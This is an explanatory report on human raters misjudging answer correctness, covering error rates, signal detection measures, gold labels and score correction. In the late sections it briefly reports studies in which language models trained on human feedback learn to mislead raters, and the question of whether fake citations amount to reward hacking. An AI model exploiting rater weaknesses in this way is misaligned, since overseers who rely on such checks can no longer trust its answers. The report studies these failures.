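# How human raters misjudge whether an answer is correct: wrong acceptances, wrong rejections and perceived difficulty

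## What does it mean for a rater to be wrong about an answer?

Correctness rating means reading a question and an answer to it, and marking the answer correct or incorrect. Researchers began to do this on a large scale in 1999, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the question-answering track of TREC-8. Voorhees and Tice, in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, describe the track as the first large evaluation of systems that answer questions on any subject. NIST's assessors marked 37,927 responses to 198 questions, according to *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day*. Today many of the answers come from language models, which are programs that generate text. The share of answers that raters accept becomes the model's score, and developers also train models on the marks so that the models produce more of what raters accept.

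A rater can go wrong by accepting an incorrect answer or by rejecting a correct one. To tell whether either has happened, we need to know what was available to the rater and who decided the right verdict.

### What the rater has to work with

The task is easiest when the rater sees a reference answer, which the organisers already take to be correct, beside the answer to grade. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians graded five language models' answers to questions from German medical flashcards, with the flashcard's answer on the screen as guidance. Much of the work in this setup is judging whether the two answers mean the same thing.

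Whether a rater is wrong still depends partly on the grading rules. Philipp and colleagues told their physicians to accept an answer only if it contained no false statements. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), the annotators accepted any response that contained one of the reference answers, and did not have to check its other claims unless these were nonsensical enough to invalidate the whole response. A response with the right name but a wrong date would fail under the physicians' rule and pass under the annotators' rule, so accepting it would be an error in the first study but not in the second.

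Other raters get no reference answer but can consult documents or search the web. For *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024), experts highlighted passages with errors in long answers and, where they could, justified their choices with web references. NIST's assessors also worked from documents, and NIST's *Human Judgments* lists "unsupported" as a possible verdict alongside correct and incorrect. These raters may err by trusting a bad source or stopping their search too early.

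A rater who grades unaided has only the question, the answer and their own knowledge. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) paid crowd workers £0.60 per pair to read a prompt and two responses and check each response for a range of errors. The instructions did not direct them to any outside material. Unaided grading can take far more work. In *MathDebugger* (2025), science and engineering graduates had to solve each mathematics problem themselves to decide correctness, using calculators and reference materials only as aids.

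The less material a task supplies, the more the judgment depends on what the rater brings to it, and the simplest way to find that out is to ask. Philipp and colleagues had their physicians rate every question as easy, medium or hard. These ratings record perceived difficulty, the rater's own report of how hard a question is, which may not match the share of people who get it wrong. Familiarity (reported prior knowledge of the subject) and interest (reported desire to know about it) are also self-reports, not tests of expertise.

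### Why a forum's tick is not a verdict

Ticks on question-and-answer forums are imperfect labels of correctness because they record whether the asker accepted an answer. Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?* defines acceptance on that programmers' forum as a sign that the answer worked for the person who asked. Some askers never come back to accept anything, and others leave the tick where it is after a better answer arrives. Microsoft gives much the same warning about accepted answers on its own Q&A site. An accepted answer may therefore fail outside the asker's situation, and a correct one may go unaccepted because it arrived late.

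Votes reflect correctness even less directly. *Help us to help you find the answer* (Beirne, 2021), a post for the user community of the chip designer Arm, advises readers to upvote responses "if you think they add value". An answer can add value by pointing to the right manual and still get the question wrong. *SemEval-2015 Task 3* (2019), a competition in picking out good forum answers, collected fresh judgements from three to five annotators for each decision.

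### Two errors and their rates

A rater makes a false positive, or wrong acceptance, by marking an incorrect answer as correct, and a false negative, or wrong rejection, by marking a correct answer as incorrect. The false positive rate is the share of *incorrect* answers that the rater accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of *correct* answers that the rater rejects, so the two rates have different denominators.

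Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are in fact correct (a base rate of 70%), and a rater grades all 1,000 with a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 30%.

| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Incorrect answers | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

The rater gives the right verdict on 630 + 210 = 840 answers, an accuracy of 84%. Of the 720 accepted answers, 630 are correct, so 87.5% of acceptances are right. Of the 280 rejected answers, 70 are correct, so only 75% of rejections are right. The rater's error rate is three times as high on incorrect answers as on correct ones, but an acceptance is still more likely to be right than a rejection because there were many more correct answers to begin with.

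Now give the same rater a harder set, in which only 200 of the 1,000 answers are correct. They accept 180 correct answers and 240 incorrect ones. Accuracy falls to 74%, and only 43% of the accepted answers are correct, although the rater's habits have not changed at all. That is the reason to report the two error rates separately, and to give the base rate with them. (The errors also distort the score of whatever system produced the answers: in the original example it comes out at 72% when the truth is 70%.)

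Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these same two error rates in an example where a language model does the grading. They give the complements of those rates, which are sensitivity, the share of correct answers that the model accepts (90% in the example), and specificity, the share of incorrect answers that it rejects (70%).

### Discrimination and criterion

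One rater may accept fewer wrong answers than another because they know more or because they are harder to convince. Researchers can't separate these two causes using accuracy, but they can with signal detection theory, at least under some assumptions. Psychologists first applied the theory to the perception of faint signals.

The account in Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, carries over to grading as follows. Each answer leaves the rater with some degree of conviction that it is right. Correct answers produce more conviction on average, but the two ranges overlap: some wrong answers look excellent and some right ones look odd. The rater accepts an answer whenever their conviction passes a threshold, the criterion. If they raise the criterion, they accept fewer wrong answers and reject more right ones. If they lower it, the reverse happens.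 To reduce both errors at once they have to reduce the overlap, which means telling right from wrong better. This ability is discrimination, and its usual measure is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(acceptance rate of correct answers) − z(false positive rate)

The function z(p) gives the point on the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has a proportion p of the curve's area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so z(0.5) = 0. Similarly, z(0.9) ≈ 1.282 and z(0.3) ≈ −0.524. The example rater accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, so d′ = z(0.9) − z(0.3) ≈ 1.81. A rater who cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones at all has a d′ of 0.

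The same two values give the position of the criterion:

c = −½ × [z(acceptance rate of correct answers) + z(false positive rate)]

In the example, c = −½ × (1.28 − 0.52), or about −0.38. This rater is lenient, because c is negative. A strict rater has a positive c, and a rater who leans neither way has a c of zero.

A strict colleague who rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts 10% of incorrect ones also has a d′ of 1.81, with a c of +0.38. The two raters are equally good at telling right from wrong, but on the original 1,000 answers the strict rater gets only 760 verdicts right, while the lenient rater gets 840. The lenient rater is more accurate here because most of the answers are correct. If the base rate were 30%, the strict rater would get 840 right and the lenient rater 760.

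The right remedy depends on which quantity has changed. Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory quality inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in the inspectors' criterion, and the remedies that work for that would fail if they had lost the ability to see the faults. Something similar could be true of tired graders, though factory inspection is only a related task.

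Other related work is closer to grading. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) computes d′ from how often people accept correct and incorrect advice from an AI system, counting only cases where the person's initial decision differed from the advice. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* applies signal detection theory to people judging whether statements are true or false.

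Readers who compare such studies need to check which way round the labels run. In *Misinformation effects in an online sample* a negative c means a leaning towards "true", which matches the usage here. In *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements*, spotting a false news item counts as the hit, so the reported c of −0.23 describes sceptical readers. Turned into the present terms, those readers accepted 20.8% of the false items and rejected 52.8% of the true ones, and their criterion was strict. (There were only two false items, so the figures are rough.)

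d′ is independent of leniency only if raters' conviction follows a bell curve for both kinds of answer, with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes/no marks cannot test this. Raters would have to give graded judgements, such as how sure they are. d′ also becomes infinite when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, which happens often when a rater has graded few answers. WISE's *Signal Detection*, a teaching page on statistics, gives the conventional fix of replacing a rate of 0 with 1/N, where N is the number of trials. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) instead adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. For a rater who wrongly accepted none of ten incorrect answers, the two fixes give values of d′ that differ by about 0.4, so small differences in d′ between raters who have graded few answers mean very little.

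### Where gold labels come from, and how they fail

This arithmetic assumes that someone knows which 700 answers are correct. Every study needs a source for its gold labels, the verdicts it treats as the truth.

The safest way to establish the correct verdict is to construct the answers so that their design determines it. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) does this with 210 short answers, each designed so that it is known which elements on a checklist are present. A variant that takes less work is to mix a few items with known labels in with the rest. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026), three annotators judged whether arguments were valid, and the organisers included eight arguments that carried a fallacy label. Two annotators caught seven of the eight, and the third caught six. Eight items can expose a careless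 annotator but are too few to give a useful estimate of an error rate.

More often the gold label comes from an answer key. The annotator who wrote one for the TREC-8 questions drew on her own knowledge, the internet and the systems' responses, and found an average of 1.4 different answers per question, according to *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day*. *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (2019) criticizes question-answering datasets for typically providing only a single string. Any other correct answer is then marked wrong, and a rater who accepts it is counted as making an error. Suppose the key misses 35 of the 700 correct answers in the example. A perfect rater would accept all 35, and the study would report a false positive rate of 35 in 335, or 10.4%, for that rater.

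The key can also be wrong, or the question itself can be flawed. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4 Vision on Brazil's National Undergraduate Computer Science Exam* (2024) describes six multiple-choice questions on which the model still disputed the official answer after a second look. A panel of three experts unanimously backed the official answer on three of them and could not agree on a correct answer for the other three. Because these questions were selected by the model's objections, they can't show how common bad exam questions are, but they do show that experts may not all accept an official answer. *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos, uses a review procedure meant to catch such cases. A second person answers each question independently and compares the result with the key. If the key is wrong, they have it corrected, and if the question allows several answers, they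 help to rewrite it.

Finally, the gold label may be the verdict of other people. Philipp and colleagues used the majority verdict of the physicians who had not abstained, and left out the 2% of answers without a majority. Lee and colleagues state in a footnote that they treat human evaluation as the ground truth. That assumption is workable in a study of an automated judge, but in a study of human raters it would rule out in advance the errors being studied.

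### Agreement is not accuracy

Without an external gold label, researchers tend to rely on inter-rater agreement, or how often raters give the same verdict. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), for instance, treats strong agreement among its three raters as a sign that their consensus is a stable reference. That consensus may be stable and still be wrong, because raters who share a misconception also agree.

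Agreement between raters is only loosely linked to their accuracy. Two raters like the one in the example, each 84% accurate, would give the same verdict on only about 75% of the answers if their mistakes were independent. If they made exactly the same mistakes, they would agree on every answer and still be only 84% accurate. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic that discounts the agreement expected by chance, would be about 0.37 for the first pair and 1 for the second. High agreement can thus come from shared knowledge or from shared errors, and shared errors also determine how much a majority vote helps.

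In the study by Philipp and colleagues, pairs of physicians who could see the reference answer gave the same verdict 84.1% of the time, with a mean kappa of 0.612. Low agreement of this kind is more informative than high agreement because opposite verdicts show that one rater has erred, except in cases where more than one verdict can be right.

### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Voorhees and Tice found that TREC-8 assessors had "legitimate differences of opinions" about whether a response answered the question, even though the questions were short and factual. According to NIST's *Judging Answer Strings*, three assessors judged every question independently, and an adjudicator examined the conflicts. NIST required an answer to match the assessor's interpretation of the question, and gave the location of the Taj Mahal as an example. The mausoleum is in Agra, but a casino in Atlantic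 City had the same name. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, kappa between two annotators was 0.88 on trivia questions and 0.75 on deliberately ambiguous ones. These figures come from one pair of annotators, both authors of the study, but one would expect agreement to be lower on ambiguous questions.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater could reasonably give more than one verdict on the same item. It may arise from ambiguity, where the item lacks needed context, or from vagueness, where the instructions do not fully define the property to rate (for example, how complete a "correct" answer must be). Unlike ordinary disagreement, which occurs between people, indeterminacy can occur with a single careful rater who sees the case for both verdicts but must choose one.

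Guerdan and colleagues call that one-box format forced choice, and contrast it with a response set, in which the rater ticks every verdict they find reasonable. They prove that response sets cannot be inferred from forced-choice marks unless raters are told what to do when both verdicts seem reasonable. Suppose 60 of 100 raters mark an answer correct and 40 mark it incorrect. Perhaps 60 are sure it is correct and 40 are sure it is not, in which case many of them are mistaken. But the marks would be the same if 30 were sure it is correct, 10 were sure it is incorrect, and the other 60 found both verdicts reasonable and split evenly when they had to choose. In that second case, most of the panel may have made no error.

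Across 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues report that validation against forced-choice marks can select automated judges that perform as much as 30% worse than the ones their own method selects. The effect may be smaller for correctness, because the tasks included toxicity, relevance and fluency as well as factual consistency, and a date or a drug dose probably leaves less room for interpretation. The researchers also had only forced-choice marks from people. They did not observe the response sets behind those marks, so they varied their assumptions about them.

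Their first recommendation is to add a clearly defined "Maybe" option for items where both verdicts are reasonable. This differs from the "Abstain" option that Philipp and colleagues gave their physicians, which was for raters who lacked the expertise to judge. A specialist may know everything relevant and still need "Maybe". Philipp and colleagues handled some of the vagueness with a rule instead: physicians had to mark an answer incorrect if it was too vague to establish correctness. Under such a rule, a rater who accepts an answer that vague has made a false positive. Without one, it is fair to call a rater wrong only when no careful and informed reader could defend their verdict.

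## How often do raters make each error, and what does that do to a measured score?

Few studies report raters' accuracy separately for correct and incorrect answers. *QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) is the largest in this report, with 354 people grading answers to factual questions. They rejected fewer than one in ten of the correct answers and accepted about half of the incorrect ones. They had the relevant passage in front of them and had been told that about half of the answers were wrong.

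### The QED rater study

Each rater saw a question and a passage with an answer highlighted, and marked the answer correct or incorrect. The questions and passages came from Natural Questions, a Google dataset that pairs questions with Wikipedia pages. Lamm and colleagues deliberately chose 100 hard cases. The 50 incorrect answers came from a question-answering model, and the 50 correct ones were official answers to questions that the same model had not been confident enough to answer. The raters were all US residents and native English speakers, and none had training for the task.

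One group of 121 raters saw only the highlighted answer. Another 117 also saw a highlight on the sentence containing it. The remaining 116 got a "QED explanation", which added highlights to show which phrases in the question and passage referred to the same thing. For example, if the question asks about the University of Michigan's stadium and the passage says "Its official capacity is 107,601", the explanation links "Its" to the stadium.

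| Group | Accuracy on correct answers | Accuracy on incorrect answers | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 90.4% | about 45% | 9.6% | about 55% |
| Sentence highlighted | 92.4% | 47.1% | 7.6% | 52.9% |
| QED explanation | 90.6% | 49.7% | 9.4% | 50.3% |

(The 45% follows from the first group's overall accuracy, which was 67.5% on a set that was half correct.)

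The raters caught only as many of the wrong answers as a coin toss would have, but they were not guessing, because they accepted correct answers far more often than incorrect ones. In the first group, d′ is about 1.17 and the criterion c is about −0.72, which means those raters had some ability to tell right from wrong and a strong bias towards "correct". Across the groups, raters marked roughly 71% of the answers as correct.

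The explanations helped a little. Lamm and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between raters and between questions, and found that the QED explanation improved accuracy on incorrect answers (p = 0.015). The evidence for the sentence highlight was weaker (p = 0.08). Compared with the highlight, though, the QED explanation seems to have made raters stricter but not more discerning. d′ is about 1.36 with the highlight and 1.31 with the full explanation, while c moves from −0.75 to −0.66. These values are approximate because they come from group averages. Lamm and colleagues interpret their results similarly, suggesting that raters become less inclined to mark an answer correct as the explanations get more complex.

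Some wrong answers fooled nearly every rater and others fooled few, so a different 50 wrong answers could have produced quite a different average false positive rate. In the statistical model, the questions varied more than the raters did. Even the wrong answers that raters caught most often were harder for them to judge than most of the correct answers.

Some of the gold labels may also be wrong. When three of the researchers annotated a much larger part of Natural Questions, they judged that 10% of the examples had no valid short answer in the passage, so the official answer was an error. If the rater study contained a similar share, about five of its 50 "correct" answers were wrong, and raters who rejected them were right. That would account for much of the 8% to 10% false negative rate, but it would not explain why raters accepted half of the incorrect answers.

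### Checks on other human labels

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, compared existing crowd workers' labels with the verdicts of SAFE, an automated checker that splits a long answer into individual facts and looks each one up with Google Search. SAFE agreed with the crowd labels on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers investigated 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. If those 100 are typical, the crowd label was wrong on about 21% of all the facts (76% of the 28% in dispute), and it may also have been wrong on some of the facts where it matched SAFE.

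This overall error rate does not separate true facts the crowd rejected from false ones it accepted. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the crowd, because the original annotators had worked from Wikipedia while the researchers could search the whole web. Annotators who marked a true fact as unsupported because Wikipedia did not mention it were counted as wrong, even though they had followed the instructions.

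*LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports a smaller check on a related task, in which crowd workers highlight errors in machine-generated text. The researchers examined 108 highlights and judged only 45.3% of them correct, even though the workers had passed a qualification test. If we treat a highlight as a rejection, more than half of the rejections were at least partly mistaken. This share differs from the false negative rate, which can be lower. In the previous section's four-cell example, a quarter of the rejections were mistaken although the rater rejected only 10% of correct answers.

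Recent papers more often publish both error rates for a language model grader. They treat human verdicts as correct, so these rates don't measure human errors. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) studied questions about statutes, and two of its authors graded a model's answers with access to the official answers and the legal documents. The automated grader wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. Since the humans had accepted 72% of the answers, its false negative rate was 10.8/72, or 15%, and its false positive rate was 0.9/28, or about 3%. The grader tended to reject answers that agreed with the official one but were less specific.

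### Why rates from different studies do not compare

A false positive rate depends heavily on which incorrect answers the raters see, so comparing these figures doesn't show that statute graders are better than trivia graders. Lamm and colleagues used wrong answers that a model had already mistaken for correct ones, and their 50–55% is an estimate for answers of that kind. Raters would presumably have caught more of them if the model had named a river when the question asked for a person.

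The base rate of correct answers differs too. Half of the answers in the QED study were correct. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* reports that NIST's assessors at TREC-8 judged 5,768 responses correct and 32,159 incorrect, a base rate of 15%. Neither error rate depends on the base rate by definition, but both may in practice, because a rater who has just rejected twenty answers in a row may start to expect the next one to be wrong and so raise their criterion, in signal detection terms. The effect of the time allowed is harder to predict, because a rater in a hurry may accept a wrong answer without opening the source that would expose the error, or reject an odd-looking correct answer without working through it.

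A small rule about what to reject can determine whether a grader looks lenient or harsh. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) compared three language models as graders of mathematics answers, with 100 judgments checked for each. Gemma-2-27b had a false positive rate of 15% and no false negatives, while GPT-4o had a false negative rate of 10% and no false positives. All of these errors involved units, so Gemma may look lenient and GPT-4o harsh only because they applied different rules about whether a number needs its unit.

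Human assessors have the same trouble with categories between right and wrong. In the question-answering track of TREC 2002, they could mark a response as wrong, unsupported, inexact or right. "Unsupported" meant that the answer was correct but the cited document did not back it up. "Inexact" meant that the response contained too much or too little text. Voorhees, in *Evaluating the Evaluation*, reports every combination of verdicts from the three assessors who judged each response, which lets us count disagreements under different rules. On 1,886 responses, the assessors did not all choose the same category. NIST counted only "right" as correct, and under that rule the assessors split on 1,349 responses. If NIST had also accepted unsupported and inexact responses, the same verdicts would have produced splits on only 959.

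An "unsure" option raises the same problem. A study that treats "unsure" as a rejection will report a higher false negative rate and a lower false positive rate than one that leaves those answers out.

### What the errors do to a score

Raters' errors matter for evaluation because the score of a system is usually the share of its answers that raters accept. Let p be the share that is really correct, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. The accepted answers consist of the correct ones that survived and the incorrect ones that slipped through:

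observed score = (1 − FNR) × p + FPR × (1 − p)

In the four-cell example, raters reject 10% of correct answers and accept 30% of wrong ones. At those rates, a system that is right 70% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72, and a system that is right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.84. The first score is 2 points too high and the second is 6 points too low, so a real gap of 20 points shrinks to 12.

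To see why, we can collect the terms in p:

observed score = FPR + (1 − FNR − FPR) × p

The bracket is called Youden's J. It is 0.6 here, so each point of real improvement adds only 0.6 of a point to the measured score. J is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for a rater who accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often, in which case every system gets the same score however good it is. The QED raters who saw no explanation had a J of about 0.35, which would reduce a real 20-point lead to a measured lead of about 7 points.

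Lee and colleagues show that the measured score is too high when a system's true accuracy, p, is below FPR/(FPR + FNR) and too low when p is above it. With an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 10%, the turning point is 75%. The same raters can therefore overstate a weak system's accuracy and understate a strong one's.

Equal error rates also distort the score unless about half of the answers are correct. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* describes an automatic grader for TREC-8 that accepts a response if it contains enough of the words in the answer key. At one setting, it accepted 6.6% of the responses that NIST's assessors had judged incorrect and rejected 6.4% of those they had judged correct. Because there were more than five times as many incorrect responses as correct ones, the wrong acceptances far outnumbered the wrong rejections. The assessors had accepted 15.2% of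 the responses, and the automatic grader would have accepted 19.8%.

A score can also be nearly right when many of the labels behind it are wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested an automated judge that decides whether the items a model recommends exist in a catalogue. The judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these 24 errors moved the measured rate by only 4 percentage points because the two kinds partly cancelled. That may be good enough for someone who wants the overall rate, but it is less useful to a developer who trains a model on the labels, because the individual labels are still wrong even when their errors cancel in the total.

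### Correcting the score

If we know the two error rates, we can run the formula backwards. Subtract FPR from both sides, then divide by J:

p = (observed score − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

For the two systems in the example, this gives (0.72 − 0.30)/0.6 = 0.70 and (0.84 − 0.30)/0.6 = 0.90, so the gap is 20 points again. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that makes mistakes. Lee and colleagues recommend it for scores from automated graders, but the algebra also applies to human raters.

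Raters' error rates are usually estimated with an audit, which takes a sample of answers, establishes the right verdicts by a more reliable method, and counts how often the ordinary raters accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones. The right verdicts might come from a panel of experts with plenty of time, or from answers built so that the verdict is known. The corrected score can be no better than those verdicts. The auditors should also work without seeing the marks they are checking, because seeing them pulls the auditors towards agreement and makes the grader look more accurate than it is. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed people the automated judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls their labels towards it.

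### When the correction fails

A small audit can badly distort the estimate, as a medical example shows. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*) estimate how common HIV was among 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey. A rapid test was positive for 12 of them, or 5.3%. To correct this figure, they use another study of the test, in which it detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 people without HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, less than half the original.

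The corrected estimate depends heavily on that one false alarm. It would have been 5.7% with no false alarms among the 32 people, and about −1%, which is impossible, with two. Edwards and colleagues put the standard error at 3.7 percentage points, more than the estimate itself, and about four-fifths of the variance comes from those 32 people. Small samples cause the same problem when people audit graders. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labelled items from outside the catalogue for one of its datasets, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset fell below zero.

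How large does an audit need to be? Take the system that scores 72%, and suppose that we have audited 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers and found the familiar rates of 10% and 30%. Even if the 72% came from an enormous number of answers, the standard variance formula puts a 95% interval of about 8 points either side of the corrected 70%. To get that down to 5 points we would have to audit about 540 answers. (A more careful calculation would change these numbers somewhat. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the original Rogan–Gladen interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation, and Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version.)

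Lee and colleagues also show how to divide a limited audit between correct and incorrect answers. They start with a small pilot, perhaps ten of each, and then audit more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty to the score. If the same raters grade a system that is right only 20% of the time, about 86% of the audit should go to incorrect answers, because the false positive rate accounts for nearly all of the error in the system's score.

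A larger audit does not help if the error rates differ between the systems under comparison. Suppose two systems are both right 70% of the time and raters reject 10% of the correct answers from each. Raters accept 20% of system A's wrong answers, which are clumsy, and 50% of system B's, which are polished. The observed scores are 69% and 78%, a gap of 9 points between equally good systems. Correcting both scores with the average false positive rate of 35% gives 62% for system A and 78% for system B, which widens the gap to 16 points. This problem can affect comparisons of a model before and after training on human feedback, since that training can raise the rate at which raters accept the model's wrong answers.

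Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data, with language models as the graders. The study compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, which has an answer key. Gemma was ahead by 4.8 points according to the key. One grader, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval far from zero. Another grader produced the same reversal.

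When Fiedler audited each system separately, the confident wrong answer disappeared, but the interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points. The correction divides by J, so a J close to zero greatly magnifies any noise in the audit. PPI++, an alternative, starts from the share of correct answers in the audited sample. It then adjusts that share by how the grader's marks on the full set differ from its marks on the sample, giving the marks less weight when the grader is poor. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than Rogan–Gladen for correct/incorrect verdicts. In his biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, and its interval still missed the true lead of 4.8.

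Lee and colleagues argue for Rogan–Gladen on the grounds that it remains valid when the share of correct answers differs between the audit and the evaluation. That is true if a rater's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct, but doubtful if it also depends on how hard the question is. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and raters accept 10% of wrong answers to easy questions and 50% of wrong answers to hard ones, whichever system gave them. A weak system gets 40% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones wrong, so its overall false positive rate is 34%. A strong system gets 5% and 45% wrong, and its overall false positive rate is 46% because nearly all of its mistakes are on hard questions.

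For cases like this, Edwards and colleagues advise letting the error rates vary with whatever they depend on. Here that would mean correcting the scores on easy and hard questions separately and then combining the results. Each correction would be noisier, however, because it would rely on a smaller part of the audit.

A corrected score can sometimes show that the audited error rates don't apply to a system. If raters accept 30% of incorrect answers and 90% of correct ones, every system should score between 30% and 90%, apart from sampling noise. A system that scores 25% would get a corrected value of −8%, which is impossible. But a possible value, such as Fiedler's estimate of a 33-point deficit, doesn't prove that the rates apply.

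### Assessor disagreement and the ranking of systems

Often the exact scores matter less than which system is better. If the raters have the same two error rates for every system and J is above zero, their errors shrink the gaps between scores without changing the order. Voorhees and Tice concluded that the relative scores of the systems at TREC-8 were stable despite the assessors' differences of opinion.

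In this test, NIST scores each system using one assessor's verdict for every question, then repeats this with the second and third assessors' verdicts. The researchers rank the systems by each set of scores and compare each ranking with the official one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. The average τ for TREC-8 was 0.956.

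Voorhees repeated the test on a harder case, TREC 2002, where systems had to return one exact answer per question instead of up to five snippets of text. The three assessors disagreed in some way on 11.8% of the 15,948 responses. The rate was low because most responses were plainly wrong. Among the 3,725 responses that at least one assessor had marked as something other than wrong, they disagreed on half. Some accepted "Kidman" as the name of Tom Cruise's wife, while others wanted "Nicole Kidman". For an event on April 20, 1999, they differed over whether April 19 was wrong or inexact.

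The rankings were slightly less stable than before. The average τ was 0.945 when the score was the number of correct answers, and 0.930 under the official measure, which gave extra credit to systems that placed the answers they were surest of first. Under the official measure, 177 pairs of systems changed places when a single assessor's verdicts replaced the official ones. Only four of those pairs were 0.05 or more apart in score, and none was 0.07 or more apart, so changing the assessor reversed only narrow leads.

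This is good evidence about differences of opinion but weaker evidence about errors. The official verdicts came from the same three assessors, and according to NIST the adjudicator usually followed the majority. A wrong answer that all three accepted would have counted as correct in every version of the scores. The test also could not reveal a system whose wrong answers all three were unusually likely to accept, which is the problem that most distorts a comparison.

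*Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), which studies a related task, gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. It collected new judgements of which texts were relevant to the queries in a 2019 TREC track. Disagreement between the old and new assessors again left the ranking of systems largely unchanged, but some models scored substantially worse under the new judgements. The paper raises the possibility that the most effective systems have overfitted to one interpretation of relevance.

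## Why do raters accept wrong answers?

Raters usually have to find something wrong with an answer to reject it, so they may accept a wrong answer simply because they miss the error. They may check only the parts that are easy to check, take good writing as a sign of correctness, know too little to recognise the error, or run out of time before they reach it. Even with the relevant passage in front of them, raters in the QED study accepted about half of the wrong answers.

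### Checking only what is easy to check

Programmers can test many answers by running the code. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023; presented at the CHI conference in 2024) examined how well 12 programmers, 11 of them students, caught errors. For each Stack Overflow question, participants read a human answer and an answer from the free version of ChatGPT, in random order and in the same format, and rated the correctness of each on a five-point scale. ChatGPT had got five of the eight questions wrong. Participants could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but they could not look the question up on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT.

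Participants overlooked the errors in ChatGPT's wrong answers 39% of the time. This figure is rough because they rated only 56 pairs of answers in total, of which about 35 would have included a wrong answer from ChatGPT. The true rate could easily be 16 points higher or lower.

According to Kabir and colleagues, participants often missed an error if finding it required running code in a development environment or working through long documentation. All 12 participants ran code from at least one answer. Ten said they read through answers looking for flaws in the logic, and seven looked up terms they did not know.

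Running the code also helps less than it seems to if the tests are too easy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot study of how people judge Python programs. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem. The raters' verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two simplest tests (r = 0.59) than with whether it was actually correct (r = 0.49). In the main study, one rater was certain that a program was correct after it passed all four of the rater's own tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

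Raters are tempted to take the same shortcut with references, because it takes seconds to see that an answer has ten references and much longer to open them. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three researchers from their own team evaluate answers from four chatbots. They tended to find an answer more credible when it had more references, and they sometimes gave good marks to answers whose references were irrelevant or did not open. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the general point that the only way to tell whether an answer that looks sourced really is sourced is to check, which takes a lot of work.

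### Taking good writing as a sign of correctness

Raters who do not check an answer's content may judge the answer by its writing. Two experiments changed the writing and measured the effect, which is better evidence than a correlation between style and ratings.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that longer explanations made participants more confident in a language model's answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The model answered multiple-choice and trivia questions, then wrote an explanation for each answer. In the main experiment on style, 179 participants saw explanations of three lengths, worded to express low, medium or high confidence, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Most participants lacked expertise in the multiple-choice subjects, some of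 which were at a professional level, so they had little else on which to base their estimates.

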